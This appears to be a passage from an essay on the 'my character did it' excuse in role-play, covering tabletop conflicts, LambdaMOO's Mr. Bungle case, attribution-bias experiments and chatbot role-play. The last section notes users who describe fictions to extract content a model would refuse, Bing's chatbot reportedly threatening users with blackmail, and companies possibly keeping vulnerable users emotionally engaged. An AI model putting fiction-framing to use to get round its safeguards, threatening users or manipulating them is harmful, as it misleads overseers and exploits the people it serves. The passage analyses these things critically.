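Other players may also doubt that the player is telling the truth. For *Social Conflict in Role-Playing Communities* (2013), Bowman interviewed 30 role-players, 20 from the United States and 10 from Europe, about conflict in tabletop, live and online games. She notes that nobody can be sure how deeply another person is immersed in a character. When a player says "it's what my character would do", others may therefore suspect a personal motive, rightly or wrongly.

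Her interviewees had reasons for suspicion. Eight described people avoiding, distrusting or attacking a character because they disliked its player. Four described people who targeted someone's character to upset the player, and two of those four interviewees had seen such people disappointed when it didn't work. But the suspicion can be mistaken. One interviewee, Mandall, had argued with another player who refused to believe that Mandall's feelings differed from his character's.

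Bowman deliberately recruited experienced players and organisers, some of them her friends or acquaintances. Her questions were broad, and most themes came up without her asking about them. So the eight are the people who happened to mention such attacks, and any of the other 22 may have seen one too. She warns against using her numbers to estimate how common a problem is.

### What a group can check

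Suppose Carla has played her dwarf for a year. The dwarf is badly wounded, and Dev's thief steals the dwarf's last healing potion and sells it. The dwarf dies. Carla is upset, and Dev says it's what his thief would do.

The other players can't see Dev's motives, but they know that he invented the thief and decided on the theft. If the game master had given him a character sheet with "steals from friends" on it, he could attribute more of the act to the game master. The other players may also remember his earlier characters. Five of Bowman's interviewees complained about players who never vary the personalities they play. If Dev's last three characters also robbed Carla's, the thief's greed is a poor explanation for the theft.

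The word "would" also makes it sound as though the thief made the decision and Dev only reported it. Klein and Voorhees object to a similar way of talking about bleed. They argue that treating bleed as something that simply happens inside players makes it harder to see what players do to one another and to hold them accountable.

Next, the others can ask whether the rules or the story called for the theft. Perhaps a curse forced the thief to steal, or the game master had given him a secret debt to pay. Some games are built around betrayal. Indie Game Reading Club gives the example of *Vampire*, whose political setting pushes the characters into brutal infighting. Dev would have a better case there, but the group might still quarrel. Ten of Bowman's interviewees thought games that encourage hostility between characters, such as *Vampire*, were inherently problematic, and twelve said competitive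 play could set the players against one another.

A greedy thief can usually act in character in several ways. He could rob a merchant, demand a share of the dwarf's gold for fetching help, or steal the potion and lose his nerve at the door. The thief's greed therefore doesn't explain why Dev chose the action that killed the dwarf. One of Bowman's interviewees cited the game designer John Wick, who considers immersion in a character selfish if it doesn't improve the story or other people's enjoyment. This seems too strict, since a player can be absorbed in a character without spoiling the game for anyone. The objection applies better to Dev, who had other options and knew what Carla would lose.

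It matters whether the player also loses something, because it is easy to be faithful to a character when only other people suffer for it. If the town guard hangs the thief, Dev has lost a character too, and his claim that he was following the thief's nature is more believable. Losing a character can hurt a great deal, and one man told Bowman that he was depressed for a year after his first one died. Another interviewee discovered a secret love affair between characters during a game and, still in character, punched one of the players, leaving a bruise that lasted for weeks. A jealous character might well throw a punch, but the player could have described it instead of hitting someone.

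Finally, the others can recall what Dev did when Carla objected. If she said, "Please don't, I'm really fond of him," and he carried on, he can no longer say he didn't know. She might have put it less directly, as EE did in *Far Verona*. Players are also allowed to want to win, so she may only have been trying to save her dwarf, but Dev could have asked.

If Dev created the thief, had other choices, left Carla with the loss and ignored her when she asked him to stop, the others can reasonably conclude that he didn't care enough about her enjoyment, whatever the thief was like. This doesn't prove what he felt. He may have had no grudge and simply found the theft funny.

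### The Mr. Bungle case

One of the best-known disputes over what a person did through a character took place in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world with more than a thousand users. Each user controlled a character in an imaginary mansion by typing what it said and did, and anyone whose character was in the same room could read it. Julian Dibbell, himself a user, reported the case in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993).

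One Monday night in March, a young man at New York University logged in as Mr. Bungle, a clown. He had a "voodoo doll", a program that let him write actions for other people's characters. In the mansion's crowded living room, unprovoked, he used it to describe a character called legba performing sexual acts on the clown. The woman who played legba cursed him throughout. Someone threw Mr. Bungle out of the room, but the doll worked at a distance, so he continued from a private room. He then targeted Starsinger, another woman's character, with more violent descriptions. He stopped only when an experienced user called Zippy trapped Mr. Bungle with another program.

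The next evening, legba's player, a doctoral student in Seattle and longtime LambdaMOO user, posted a furious complaint. She wrote that voodoo dolls were mostly amusing, but later told Dibbell she had been crying as she wrote. *The Virtual and the Physical*, a later commentary, takes her reaction as evidence that nobody can entirely leave the body out of online life.

A day later she asked for Mr. Bungle to be "toaded", which in LambdaMOO meant deleting both the character and the account. As many as 50 users supported her, and about a dozen opposed it. But only the administrators, known as wizards, could toad someone, and four months earlier they had announced that they would no longer settle social disputes. They would only carry out the community's decisions, and the community had no way to make them.

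Users disagreed about how to proceed. Some argued that LambdaMOO had no rule against what Mr. Bungle had done, so nobody could legitimately toad him until it had rules and perhaps courts. Others wanted the wizards to take charge again. A third group preferred technical defences, such as a command that hides another user's text, but everyone in the living room except the woman who used it would still have seen the attack. The anarchists, who included legba's player, disliked punishment in principle. They described toading as a kind of banishment and wanted to build a consensus for it.

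About 30 people met online on the third evening to discuss it. One suggested that it might be better to release violent tendencies in a virtual world than in real life. The others objected so quickly that he withdrew the idea and apologised. His argument might have been a fair defence of a violent story among people who had chosen to take part, but neither woman had agreed to what Mr. Bungle's player did.

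Then Mr. Bungle came in, and they asked him why he had done it. He replied that he had been using a psychological device called "thought-polarization" and that it was "purely a sequence of events with no consequence on my RL [real-life] existence". He then alternated between remorse, sarcasm and belligerence, and some people began to think that he might not deserve to be deleted. The meeting broke up without a decision, and a wizard called JoeFeedback later deleted Mr. Bungle on his own.

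### What was missing

Mr. Bungle's player didn't claim that a sadistic clown would naturally behave like this, and the excuse would hardly have helped him, because he had written the clown himself and no rule or story called for the attack. Dibbell points out that the player could just as easily have had Mr. Bungle float near the ceiling, showering everyone with sweets. He also continued the attack after one victim had cursed him and someone had thrown him out.

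Most obviously, the women had not consented. LambdaMOO's users often had virtual sex, which Dibbell describes as emotionally powerful, but each person wrote their own part. Mr. Bungle's player used the doll to write the women's parts as well as his own.

The shared frame was incomplete. Everyone understood that the clown and the mansion were imaginary, but the people in the living room had come to chat and hadn't agreed to a story in which this might happen. No one else knew about the psychological experiment he later claimed to be conducting.

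His remark about consequences concerned only his own life. Logging off may have left him exactly as he was before, but legba's player was in tears a day later, so for her the consequences weren't confined to the fiction.

The markers of play, on the other hand, were all there. His character was a clown with a voodoo doll, and nobody could have mistaken it for a man in a real living room. But these markers were no defence, because the women were complaining about what he had done to them through the fiction, in front of everyone they knew there. They never claimed that he had touched them.

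Dibbell writes that only newcomers or sociopaths thought as Mr. Bungle's player did, and that the player had been around too long to be a newcomer. This implies that he was a sociopath, but two sentences typed in front of a hostile crowd are thin evidence for that. They support a narrower judgement, that he had used two people for his own amusement or experiment and didn't seem to think they mattered. Dibbell also wasn't there on the night of the attack, and he admits he had become so absorbed in LambdaMOO that he might not be an ideal guide to it. But he says the events themselves were not in dispute.

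The users who wanted rules before any toading still had a point. People didn't need a written rule to think badly of Mr. Bungle's player, since he could see that the women were objecting. Deleting someone's account is different, because one administrator can do it to anybody. Pavel Curtis, LambdaMOO's chief architect, seems to have drawn a similar lesson. When he returned from a business trip, he set up petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. Within eight months, the users had held about a dozen votes. They had gained a command for ejecting disruptive guests and a form of arbitration, in which both sides agreed on a judge who could impose any penalty up to toading. They kept arguing about whether these arrangements should become more like real law or disappear. Twenty years after the original report, The Daily Beast's *The Original Internet Abuse Story* credited that report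 with setting the stage for debates about online communities and the limits of free speech there.

### Too lenient or too harsh

A group that always accepts the excuse gives cover to anyone who wants to hurt another player. Bill Maxwell, one of Bowman's interviewees, had run a *Vampire* game in which a player took revenge on a former lover by writing an abuse fantasy about that person into their own character's actions between sessions. Such vile behavior would have seemed normal for a vampire if Maxwell had looked only at the character, but he knew about the relationship and threw the player out.

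Groups may be slow to exclude players who behave badly. Bowman found that role-playing communities often frown on excluding people, particularly in the United States, and tolerate bad behaviour to be inclusive. She connects this with a popular essay on geek culture, which suggests that people who have felt rejected come to see anyone who excludes others as evil. Six interviewees also worried about players who used dismissive remarks to avoid dealing with the trouble a game had caused.

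Refusing the excuse too readily can be just as unfair. Stef Howsare's character seized power and became prince in an online *Vampire* game, where this was an ordinary ambition for a character. Other players sent death threats to Howsare personally. She knew the threats weren't serious and the senders didn't know where she lived, but she was in shock and felt she couldn't go on playing if this was what being prince involved.

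Much less than a death threat would put most players off playing cruel characters. If Anna expects people to avoid her after every cruel scene, she will play a kind duchess next time, and everyone else will play kind characters too, leaving the knight with nobody to defy. Tragedy would suffer as well, since its characters often do harm because they can't act against their nature. If everyone has enjoyed the greed of Dev's thief all year, the group may even feel cheated if he suddenly turns generous when his greed would hurt someone.

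Role-players met the same suspicion during the Satanic Panic, and EN World suggests that this history has made some gamers touchy about bleed. The article discusses *Consent in Gaming*, a Monte Cook Games guide, which mentions that a player may get angry with another player over something the other player's character did. The guide recommends talking about the difference between characters and players "early and often". EN World adds that friends may have worked out their expectations over years, while strangers haven't and may need more explicit tools.

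Six of Bowman's interviewees suggested planning conflicts between characters before the game. If Dev had done this with Carla, she might have accepted a betrayal as long as the dwarf survived, or even suggested a more painful one. With her agreement, he could have made the thief as treacherous as he liked.

When nobody has planned anything, the group can ask Dev to leave Carla's characters alone for a while without deciding whether to believe him or call him a bully. This takes much less evidence than judging what he is like, and if he turns out to be innocent, he will have missed only a few chances to steal in the game.

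### After the breach

Bowman's interviewees most often recommended that players in conflict discuss their feelings out of character, which twenty-one of them suggested. Sixteen suggested asking the organisers for support or mediation, and fourteen recommended getting to know the other players outside the game. When Brandi Dunn started larping, she assumed that people were like their characters because she knew only their characters, and she thought that having coffee together could help.

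Dev might begin by apologizing to Carla and admitting that he noticed she was upset and carried on anyway. "I'm sorry about your dwarf, but it's what my thief would do" only repeats the excuse. He also needs to apologize as himself, because even a moving speech by the thief over the dwarf's grave would leave Carla to guess whether Dev means it.

The group can also rewind the scene and decide that the thief never took the potion. This gives Carla her dwarf back, which an apology can't do. It works best soon after the event. Once the others have built an evening's play on the dwarf's death, undoing it would be unfair to them, so the group might give the dwarf's story a better ending instead. Seven interviewees recommended resolving unfinished storylines meaningfully to reduce lingering bad feelings. But if Dev robbed the dwarf to get back at Carla, she may not want to play with him even if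 the dwarf is alive.

Eleven interviewees suggested that some people need time apart. Ten thought that organisers should remove a player who was at fault, temporarily or for good. Removal protects the person who was hurt, but it can divide everyone else. Maxwell's decision to eject the vengeful *Vampire* player led to fifteen years of unresolved anger, including from his brother. The anger doesn't make the decision wrong, because keeping the player would have left the former lover to either put up with the abuse or leave.

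Exclusion is harder to enforce online. Within days of the toading, a new character called Dr. Jest appeared in LambdaMOO and began stuffing other characters into a jar that contained a tiny model of Mr. Bungle. The wizards had deleted Mr. Bungle, but the same man had apparently returned with a new internet account. Dibbell reports that few users were surprised, since they had always known how easily he could come back. Fifty-two people signed a petition to toad Dr. Jest as well, but it hadn't reached a ballot by the time Dibbell wrote.

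Dr. Jest was still strange but much less aggressive. Dibbell thought the punishment had affected the man and eventually decided to ask him for an interview. By then Dr. Jest had stopped logging in, and Dibbell couldn't tell whether his player had lost interest or come back again as somebody else.

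## Whether observers separate the player from the character

Suppose the game master had ruled that a curse forced Dev's thief to steal the healing potion. Dev would have had no say in the theft, so Carla should learn nothing about him from it. She might still trust him a little less the following week. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have used mostly essays and speeches to test whether knowing about a role is enough to make people accept the alibi.

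### Essays written to order

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) had 51 psychology students at Duke University read a mediocre exam answer of about 200 words that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. The exam question, which came first in the booklet, either told the writer which side to take or let him choose. The students then filled in ten items about Cuba as they thought the writer honestly would. Scores could run from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly for him. The students' own views averaged about 32.

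When a writer had chosen his side, readers mostly believed he meant what he wrote. They rated the defender's support for Castro at 59.6 and the critic's at 17.4. When the exam question had dictated the side, they rated the defender at 44.1 and the critic at 22.9. Readers knew nothing else that distinguished the two writers, so they would have given both the same score if they had disregarded the assigned essays completely. The scores still differed by 21 points, compared with 42 for the chosen essays, so assignment weakened the inference from essay to attitude by about half.

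Readers disagreed much more about the assigned defence of Castro than about the freely chosen one, with more than ten times the variance in their estimates. Jones and Harris thought that some readers had relied mainly on the essay, while others had dismissed it almost entirely because the writer had no choice. If role-players differ as much, one person at a table may fully accept Dev's explanation while another hardly accepts it, even if both believe he is telling the truth.

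Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students in case some readers had missed or doubted the instruction. They presented the essay as a draft for a college debate and told readers that the team's adviser had either assigned the debater a side or let him choose. The readers clearly understood this. Those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, but they still judged him to be much more pro-Castro than a debater assigned the opposite side.

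Some of these students first had to write a speech for a side the experimenters assigned. This might have reminded them how little such a speech reveals, but it made no systematic difference to how they judged the debater. With only eight or nine people in each of these groups, Jones and Harris could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that larpers who have played villains will automatically be fairer to other people's villains.

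Readers also noticed reluctance. In other groups, the debater was told to take one side but wrote a balanced speech. Readers placed him at about 40 if he had been told to attack Castro, and at 33 if he had been told to defend him. If Anna draws the part of the duchess and keeps softening her insults, the others may conclude that she dislikes being cruel. But then a player who commits fully to the part could look worse than one who plays it badly.

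In the third experiment, 121 men listened to recordings of a student arguing for or against racial segregation. This time, the student received a list of ready-made arguments, so listeners had less reason to think that he had come up with them himself. When the speaker had chosen his side, listeners' estimates of his views differed by about 52 points between the two kinds of speech, on a scale from 15 to 105. When he hadn't, the gap was again roughly half as large, at 30 points for a northern speaker and 25 for a southern one.

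### What happened when others repeated the experiment

*Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes* (Nalipay, 2017) repeated the first experiment with 145 college students in the Philippines. The essays defended or criticised a new law on reproductive health, and the scale again ran from 10 to 70. The table gives the average estimate of the writer's true attitude in each condition.

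| Experiment | Chose to defend | Chose to criticise | Told to defend | Told to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris, first | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Jones and Harris, second | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 |
| Nalipay | 54.0 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 31.5 |

In Nalipay's experiment, it made no significant difference whether the writer had a choice. The assigned writers were still rated 21 points apart (a little over two standard deviations). Taken at face value, this result is worse for role-players than the original one, because knowing about the assignment didn't help at all. But the writer in the free-choice condition was asked only for an essay on the law, written like the opening of a debate. The Cuban exam question had explicitly let the writer take either side, but this one didn't. Some readers may have thought the writer had little choice, which would have made the two conditions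 more alike.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated published psychology experiments in many laboratories, includes a far larger test. In it, 7,197 people judged a student's real opinion of the death penalty from an essay, knowing that the student had been given no choice of side. On a scale from 1 to 15, they rated the writer who argued for it at 11.0 and the writer who argued against it at 4.5. The difference was 1.82 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. They also expected each writer to express much the same view after the assignment, when he was free to say what he thought.

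Every writer in this version had an assigned side, so the results can't show how much the assignment reduced the inference. But they make it very unlikely that the original result, from a few dozen American students, was due to chance. The size of the effect may vary between countries. In the study that the project repeated, 58 American students rated the two writers 7.5 points apart, while 49 Japanese students rated them only about 2 points apart, a difference that could have been chance. Nalipay cites other research that found the tendency in both individualist and collectivist cultures, but more strongly in individualist ones.

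### What the writer still decides

Jones and Harris suggested that a writer who is assigned a position still reveals something about his beliefs, because he chooses which points to make and how warmly to make them. Readers may have thought that someone who could put together a decent case for Castro must believe at least some of it. Jones and Harris would have expected readers to infer nothing about his beliefs if he had merely read out somebody else's speech under strong pressure.

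In *Many Labs 2*, people who found an essay more persuasive also drew a stronger conclusion about its writer, which fits this explanation. But they rated the persuasiveness themselves, so they may have found an essay more persuasive because they thought its writer was sincere.

Nalipay describes another explanation, in which people judge others in two steps. They first infer, more or less automatically, that someone is the way he acts. They then correct for his situation, but this takes effort, and they often don't correct enough. On this view, a person could know that the debater had no choice and still stay too close to her first impression. She would also correct less well when she was tired or busy, as most people at a weekend larp are by Saturday night.

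These explanations can both be true. If the first is right, the others are partly responding to what Anna actually chose, such as the story about the battle or the order to kneel, so she could strengthen her alibi by letting the organiser write the insult. If the second is right, even an insult that someone else wrote could count against her.

### Actors who play brutal men

People ask actors who play doctors for medical advice, and fans are sometimes hostile to those who play soap-opera villains, even though a scriptwriter has supplied every line. Acting is close to the case in which Jones and Harris expected observers to make no inference. Tal-Or and Papirman (2007), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Attributing Fictional Figures' Characteristics to the Actors*, used scenes from television dramas to test whether viewers attribute characters' traits to the actors. The fundamental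 attribution error is the habit of explaining someone's behaviour by their personality while neglecting their situation.

In the first of two studies summarised in OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2014), participants read a short description of an actor, then spent ten minutes watching him play either a kind, sympathetic man or a ruthless, brutal one. They then rated the actor's own personality. In a pilot test, 15 people who had read only the description had rated him almost exactly at the neutral midpoint. Participants who had seen him play the kind man rated him higher on positive traits than those who had seen him play the brutal one, and the effect was large by the usual conventions.

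The television viewers are harder to defend than Jones and Harris's readers, who could point out that an assigned essay contains some evidence about its writer. The viewers were all rating the same man, and the researchers had decided which scene each of them saw, so the two groups' average ratings couldn't both have been right. The actor had some freedom in how he delivered his lines, and many actors can turn down a part, but he had taken both of these parts, and neither scene could change how kind or cruel he was.

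In the second study, some participants saw one scene and others saw both, in random order. The same pattern appeared, with small to medium effects. Viewers who saw only the brutal character were more likely to attribute the character's traits to the actor than viewers who saw only the kind one. If this also holds in games, playing a villain hurts a player's reputation more than playing a hero helps it.

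Seeing the actor in both roles didn't make viewers less likely to confuse him with his character, although it should have reminded them that he was acting. The second scene influenced their ratings more than the first. A larper therefore can't count on having played a gentle character to make up for a cruel one played later. However, the viewers saw two clips in one sitting, while people who larp together may see each other in ten roles over several years and meet out of character in between.

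Viewers who felt more absorbed in the story also confused the actor with the character more. This is awkward for larpers, who often want to be as absorbed as possible. A more convincing duchess makes the feast better fiction, but she could also be harder for Ben to separate from Anna.

### Games and jokes

Video games let researchers compare people who control a character with people who only watch. Walter and Tsfati, in *Interactive Experience and Identification as Predictors of Attributing Responsibility in Video Games*, had some participants play the crime game *Grand Theft Auto IV* and others watch someone else play it, to find out whether playing changed how people explained the main character's antisocial behaviour. Those who played identified with him, unlike those who only watched.

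Walter and Tsfati asked about responsibility for what the fictional criminal did, so their experiment doesn't show whether watchers thought worse of the player. But it gives a reason to be cautious about applying the other experiments to role-play. The people who judged essay writers and actors were readers and viewers, while Ben judges Anna after playing a character himself all evening.

None of these experiments involved a joke, but they suggest how "I was only joking" might fare. Suppose a colleague calls Ben useless in a meeting, sees his face fall and says she was joking. By then he has already formed an impression. The American and Japanese students who judged essays on the death penalty were in a similar position, because they learned about the assignment only after reading the essay. The Americans still drew strong conclusions about the writer, even though the researchers themselves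 had told them he had no choice. Ben has only his colleague's word that she was joking, and nobody had told her to joke.

The comparison is less useful for a joke that everyone recognises at once. If the colleague calls Ben useless in a pompous voice just after he has rescued the project, he may never take the words as criticism, so he has no first impression to correct. Finding out how much the excuse helps would take a different experiment, in which one group of listeners knows from the start that the remark is a joke and another learns it only afterwards. It would also need separate measures of how much listeners blame the speaker and what they think she is like, because Ben might let the remark go and still suspect that his colleague meant it.

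### The part that came out of a hat

Stark goes further and claims that drawing the serial killer's part out of a hat removes the player's responsibility for it. The essay experiments partly support this. In both the American debates and the American exam answers, people drew weaker conclusions from an assigned position than from a chosen one, so a player who draws the killer should face less suspicion than one who asks for the part. But in all of these experiments, people still drew some conclusions from an assigned position.

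Stark is writing about responsibility, however, and the experiments measured what observers thought a person believed or was like. These judgments can differ. In their first experiment, Jones and Harris found that readers rated assigned writers slightly more favourably than those who chose their own position, perhaps out of sympathy, even while they attributed the assigned opinions to them. The difference in ratings didn't reappear in the second experiment, so it may have been chance. Even so, larpers might not blame a man for drawing the role of the killer and still find him a bit creepy after the game.

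Drawing a role from a hat may also be a better excuse than being assigned it by an instructor. Readers could suspect that the debating adviser gave the pro-Castro side to someone who rather liked Castro, just as a game master might cast a domineering player as a duchess. A fair draw would remove that suspicion, but none of the experiments told participants that chance had picked the writer's side. Observers might therefore infer less about a person's real views after a draw from a hat than participants did in these experiments.

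The draw accounts only for what is written on the slip, though. In *White Death*, a wordless larp about doomed settlers, Stark drew a slip saying that her character's fingers always pointed at the ground and her head lolled to one side. Nobody would then take her posture as a sign of her own personality. But players were improvising when they fought over cups of sugar and tore up the paper that represented one another's faith. Stark holds that players build characters out of their own personalities, and she cites the improvisation teacher Keith Johnstone, who thought that whatever seems obvious to a performer reveals something true about her. If they are right, other players may learn a little about Anna from how she plays the duchess, even if she got the part by chance.

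### Strangers and co-players

Jones and Harris told participants that the study was about whether people can judge someone's attitudes from very limited information. Participants then had to estimate the writer's attitude from little besides his essay. In ordinary life, many of them might have formed no opinion of him. They also had no relationship with him to lose and had never promised to disregard what he wrote.

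Unlike the people who read the essays about Cuba, Ben agreed to treat the insults as the duchess's, not Anna's, and he has other evidence about Anna. Stark points out that larpers often meet in a workshop before the game, where they can begin to trust one another as people. She also writes that players often respond to one another through their own characters, so Ben's knight may hate the duchess all evening without Ben forming any view of Anna. But Ben is also the one on his knees, and he may find it harder than the readers did to correct a first impression.

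The experiments are probably a better guide to how outsiders will judge Anna. Her sister, watching twenty seconds of the feast on her phone, is in much the same position as the television viewers, except that she has known Anna all her life. The caterer's waiter doesn't have that history with her. If someone explained to him that Anna drew the role of duchess out of a hat, he might believe it and still be a little wary of her.

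Larpers could test Stark's claim at their next feast. Beforehand, the players would rate one another's kindness, and then half would draw their parts by lot and half would choose them. They would rate one another again on Sunday and a month later, and strangers who had seen only a recording would rate them too. If drawing parts by lot stops people from inferring what a player is like from her part, Ben's opinion of Anna should change no more when she draws the cruel duchess than when she draws a kindly nun.

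## What is missing when one user declares a fiction to a language model

Suppose Anna is preparing next year's feast and needs a speech for the duchess, who has starved a rebellious town into surrender and now tells its people that their hunger is their own fault. Anna describes the scene to a chatbot and asks for the speech in the duchess's voice. Within seconds, the chatbot writes an elegant, contemptuous speech of two hundred words.

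Thirty people made the game together at the manor, but in the chat Anna declared the fiction on her own and a program generated everything else. Several of the conditions that protected her at the feast seem to be missing, yet it's hard to see what anyone could hold against her.

### How a chat model takes up a part

Developers train a large language model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this produces a conversation. Before the user's first message, the developer inserts a hidden introduction that announces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, usually followed by some sample conversation. The model then continues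 the text with what such a speaker would plausibly say. On this account, the chatbot is playing a part from its first reply, even if the part is just a polite assistant.

Anna's request then adds to the description. As a conversation goes on, the user's messages can extend or replace the part the developer wrote, and Shanahan and his co-authors note that users may do this "deliberately or unwittingly". The training text contains many novels and screenplays, so the model can draw on many examples of haughty duchesses.

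Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to an improviser, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. Suppose someone asks it to think of an object, then tries to guess the object with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only generates answers that fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and has it generate the final answer twice, it may name two different objects. In the same way, whether the duchess is secretly ashamed of herself may not be settled until the chatbot writes a line that settles it. Dev at least knew whether he had a grudge when his thief took the potion, but they argue that the chatbot has no "true authentic voice" behind the parts it plays.

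They were writing about base models, which have had only the first, predictive stage of training, and they left open how well the role-play account fits chatbots, which companies train further to behave in particular ways. Later work suggests that this further training produces a fairly stable default character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues compared activity inside three openly available models as they played 275 characters. In that activity, the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the trained assistant. The models tended to stay near the assistant in conversations about coding but to drift away from it in conversations that were emotional or about the models' own nature. The default character therefore has a special status, although a conversation can still move the model out of it.

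### Whose alibi it is

If Ben finds the speech on Anna's laptop, he may wonder whether she enjoys this sort of thing. She can tell him that it is for the larp, and he will probably believe her because he knows the duchess. This user's alibi works much as it did at the feast, except that the act in question is Anna's request. Other people still decide what to conclude about her from it.

A player's alibi separates a real person from a fictional one, but if Shanahan and his co-authors are right, a base model has no real person to separate from the duchess. They consider it half right to think that a chatbot's abusive outburst exposes its true nature. The outburst shows that the model can produce such a character, but not that it hides a being with plans of its own.

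Ben may have a more practical worry, that the chatbot will be just as contemptuous when he asks it for a soup recipe. He can check by asking for one in a new conversation. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a similar check for a chatbot that plays a dishonest car dealer, in which someone poses as two buyers who know different things about the same car and compares what the dealer tells each of them. If the contempt appears only when a user asks for a villain, it is part of the role. But if the chatbot is also contemptuous when asked for a recipe, "it was only playing a role" may still correctly describe how the model works, but it is no longer reassuring.

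The developer could use the excuse too, by saying that its product only played the part the user requested. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint that Anna's duchess was rude about a fictional town, but a poor one if the user requested no such part. After Microsoft built a model into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that it had threatened them with blackmail or declared its love. Shanahan and his co-authors can explain the declarations of love, since the rejected lover is a familiar figure in fiction. But Microsoft chose to release the chatbot to the public, so it was much like a game master who wrote a character sheet and also decided who would play.

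A good alibi for one of the three doesn't excuse the others. Anna may have excellent reasons for wanting a villain while the company has been careless about what its villains will say. Or the company may have taken every reasonable precaution, and the user may have lied about the story.

### A story that only one side has announced

When people key an activity, everyone involved knows that it is play. It is unclear what knowing this could mean for a chatbot, and Shanahan and colleagues think it is a mistake to say that one literally has beliefs. But in Montola's account, players' pictures of the game only need to lead to compatible results, which Anna can check for. The duchess addresses the townspeople, not Anna, and when Anna asks in her own voice how long the speech would take to read aloud, the chatbot gives a number of minutes without sneering. This is close enough to a shared frame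 for writing a speech.

However, the players' contract also included promises, such as Ben's promise not to hold the feast against Anna. A chatbot can generate the words of such a promise, but it won't meet Anna on Monday and have to decide whether to keep it. Anna may also know less than she thinks about the terms of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, notes that users may be unaware of messages from an app's developer. If the developer had told the model to keep every character likeable, Anna would see only that her duchess was oddly warm.

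Anna's speech comes closest to keying, because it is a sincere story and nobody is misled about its purpose. Other people describe a fiction to get content that a model would otherwise refuse to produce. This is closer to fabrication, although if the model has no beliefs, the people misled are those at the company who decided to allow stories and meant genuine ones.

A company can't see into a user's mind any more than Carla could see into Dev's, but it can read the text. If Anna removes the duchess, the town and the siege from her speech, only some insults with no target remain. A passage that would be just as useful for harming someone without its characters needs a better justification than being fiction. This is true even when the user is a sincere novelist, so the company often doesn't have to decide whether the user is lying.

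A user can also stop treating a story as fiction without telling anyone, or without noticing. Suppose Ben has spent a month writing scenes with a chatbot in which his knight courts a lady at a neighbouring castle. One night he types, "Do you think about me when I'm away?" The knight might well ask this, but so might Ben, in the same words. This is an unstaged misframing, as when Ben mistook the village bell for the end of the game, except that now he is the only person in the conversation.

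Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model that can't tell whether a user has changed the subject should lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies, while considering cues such as the time between messages. This is sensible for most stories, since a writer doesn't want to announce the fiction again in every message. But it could lead the lady to answer yes, she thinks of him constantly. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a vulnerable user who comes to see a chatbot as having human feelings is open to emotional manipulation. If a company noticed many users in Ben's position and left the lady as she was because those users stayed longer, it would be doing what Anna did when she saw the open doublet and carried on.

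Teenagers may be especially likely to end up in this situation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified its principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens" in August.

### Rules for playing a part

OpenAI deals with much of this by ranking instructions. Its own most basic rules come first, then its other rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. In the 2025 version, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning swearing. A game master who announces a pirate game does much the same, because everyone at the table can work out what kind of language to expect.

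Changing a more important default requires an explicit request from the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes truthfulness and objectivity among these defaults, on the grounds that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to say so. If Ben's knight asks the lady whether moonlight cures fevers, the model can say yes as the lady, because the story plainly calls for it. If the conversation has moved from the story to Ben's own fever, he hasn't asked for a false answer, and the romantic tone shouldn't count as a request for one.

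OpenAI also gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, or mock them for fun, which the model should generally do despite a default against abuse. This is one of the few cases in which a single user can give all the consent needed, because the person asking is also the person being insulted. If Anna asked for a roast of Ben, the request would look the same, but Ben would not have consented.

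A fictional story does not suspend the highest rules, which forbid, among other things, help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also tells its models not to let their own earlier messages affect how they interpret higher-ranking principles. A model that has played the duchess as ruthless for many pages therefore has no reason to interpret the rules more loosely on the next one.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI also removed most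 of its detailed advice on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The 2025 version said the model was designed to play only one participant in a conversation, called the assistant, which is close to how Shanahan puts it.

One rule in the new version, as thezvi quotes it, applies almost directly to fiction. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if someone has called the task a simulation. If Anna had given a chatbot access to Ben's phone and announced a scene at court, her announcement alone wouldn't have allowed the chatbot to treat a resignation text as imaginary. The blogger finds it odd that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since an action's direct effects are just as real. That objection seems right, because Ben's employer would receive the text whether sending it was the point of the scene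 or a side effect.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its comparable document a constitution. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that Claude should be able to take on other voices and personas like a good actor, while its underlying values stay the same. This assumes that a player exists behind the character, or at least that training can produce something that functions as one. Anthropic also wants Claude to resist people who use role-play to undermine its values.

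The constitution also distinguishes sincere assertions from performance. A false line in a role-play that the user set up doesn't count as a lie, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. So if Ben asks the lady whether she is real, Claude's answer depends on whether Ben is asking sincerely or speaking as the knight. An onlooker had the same difficulty interpreting the kneeling man's "Stop, please!", even though she could see his face, which Claude can't do with Ben.

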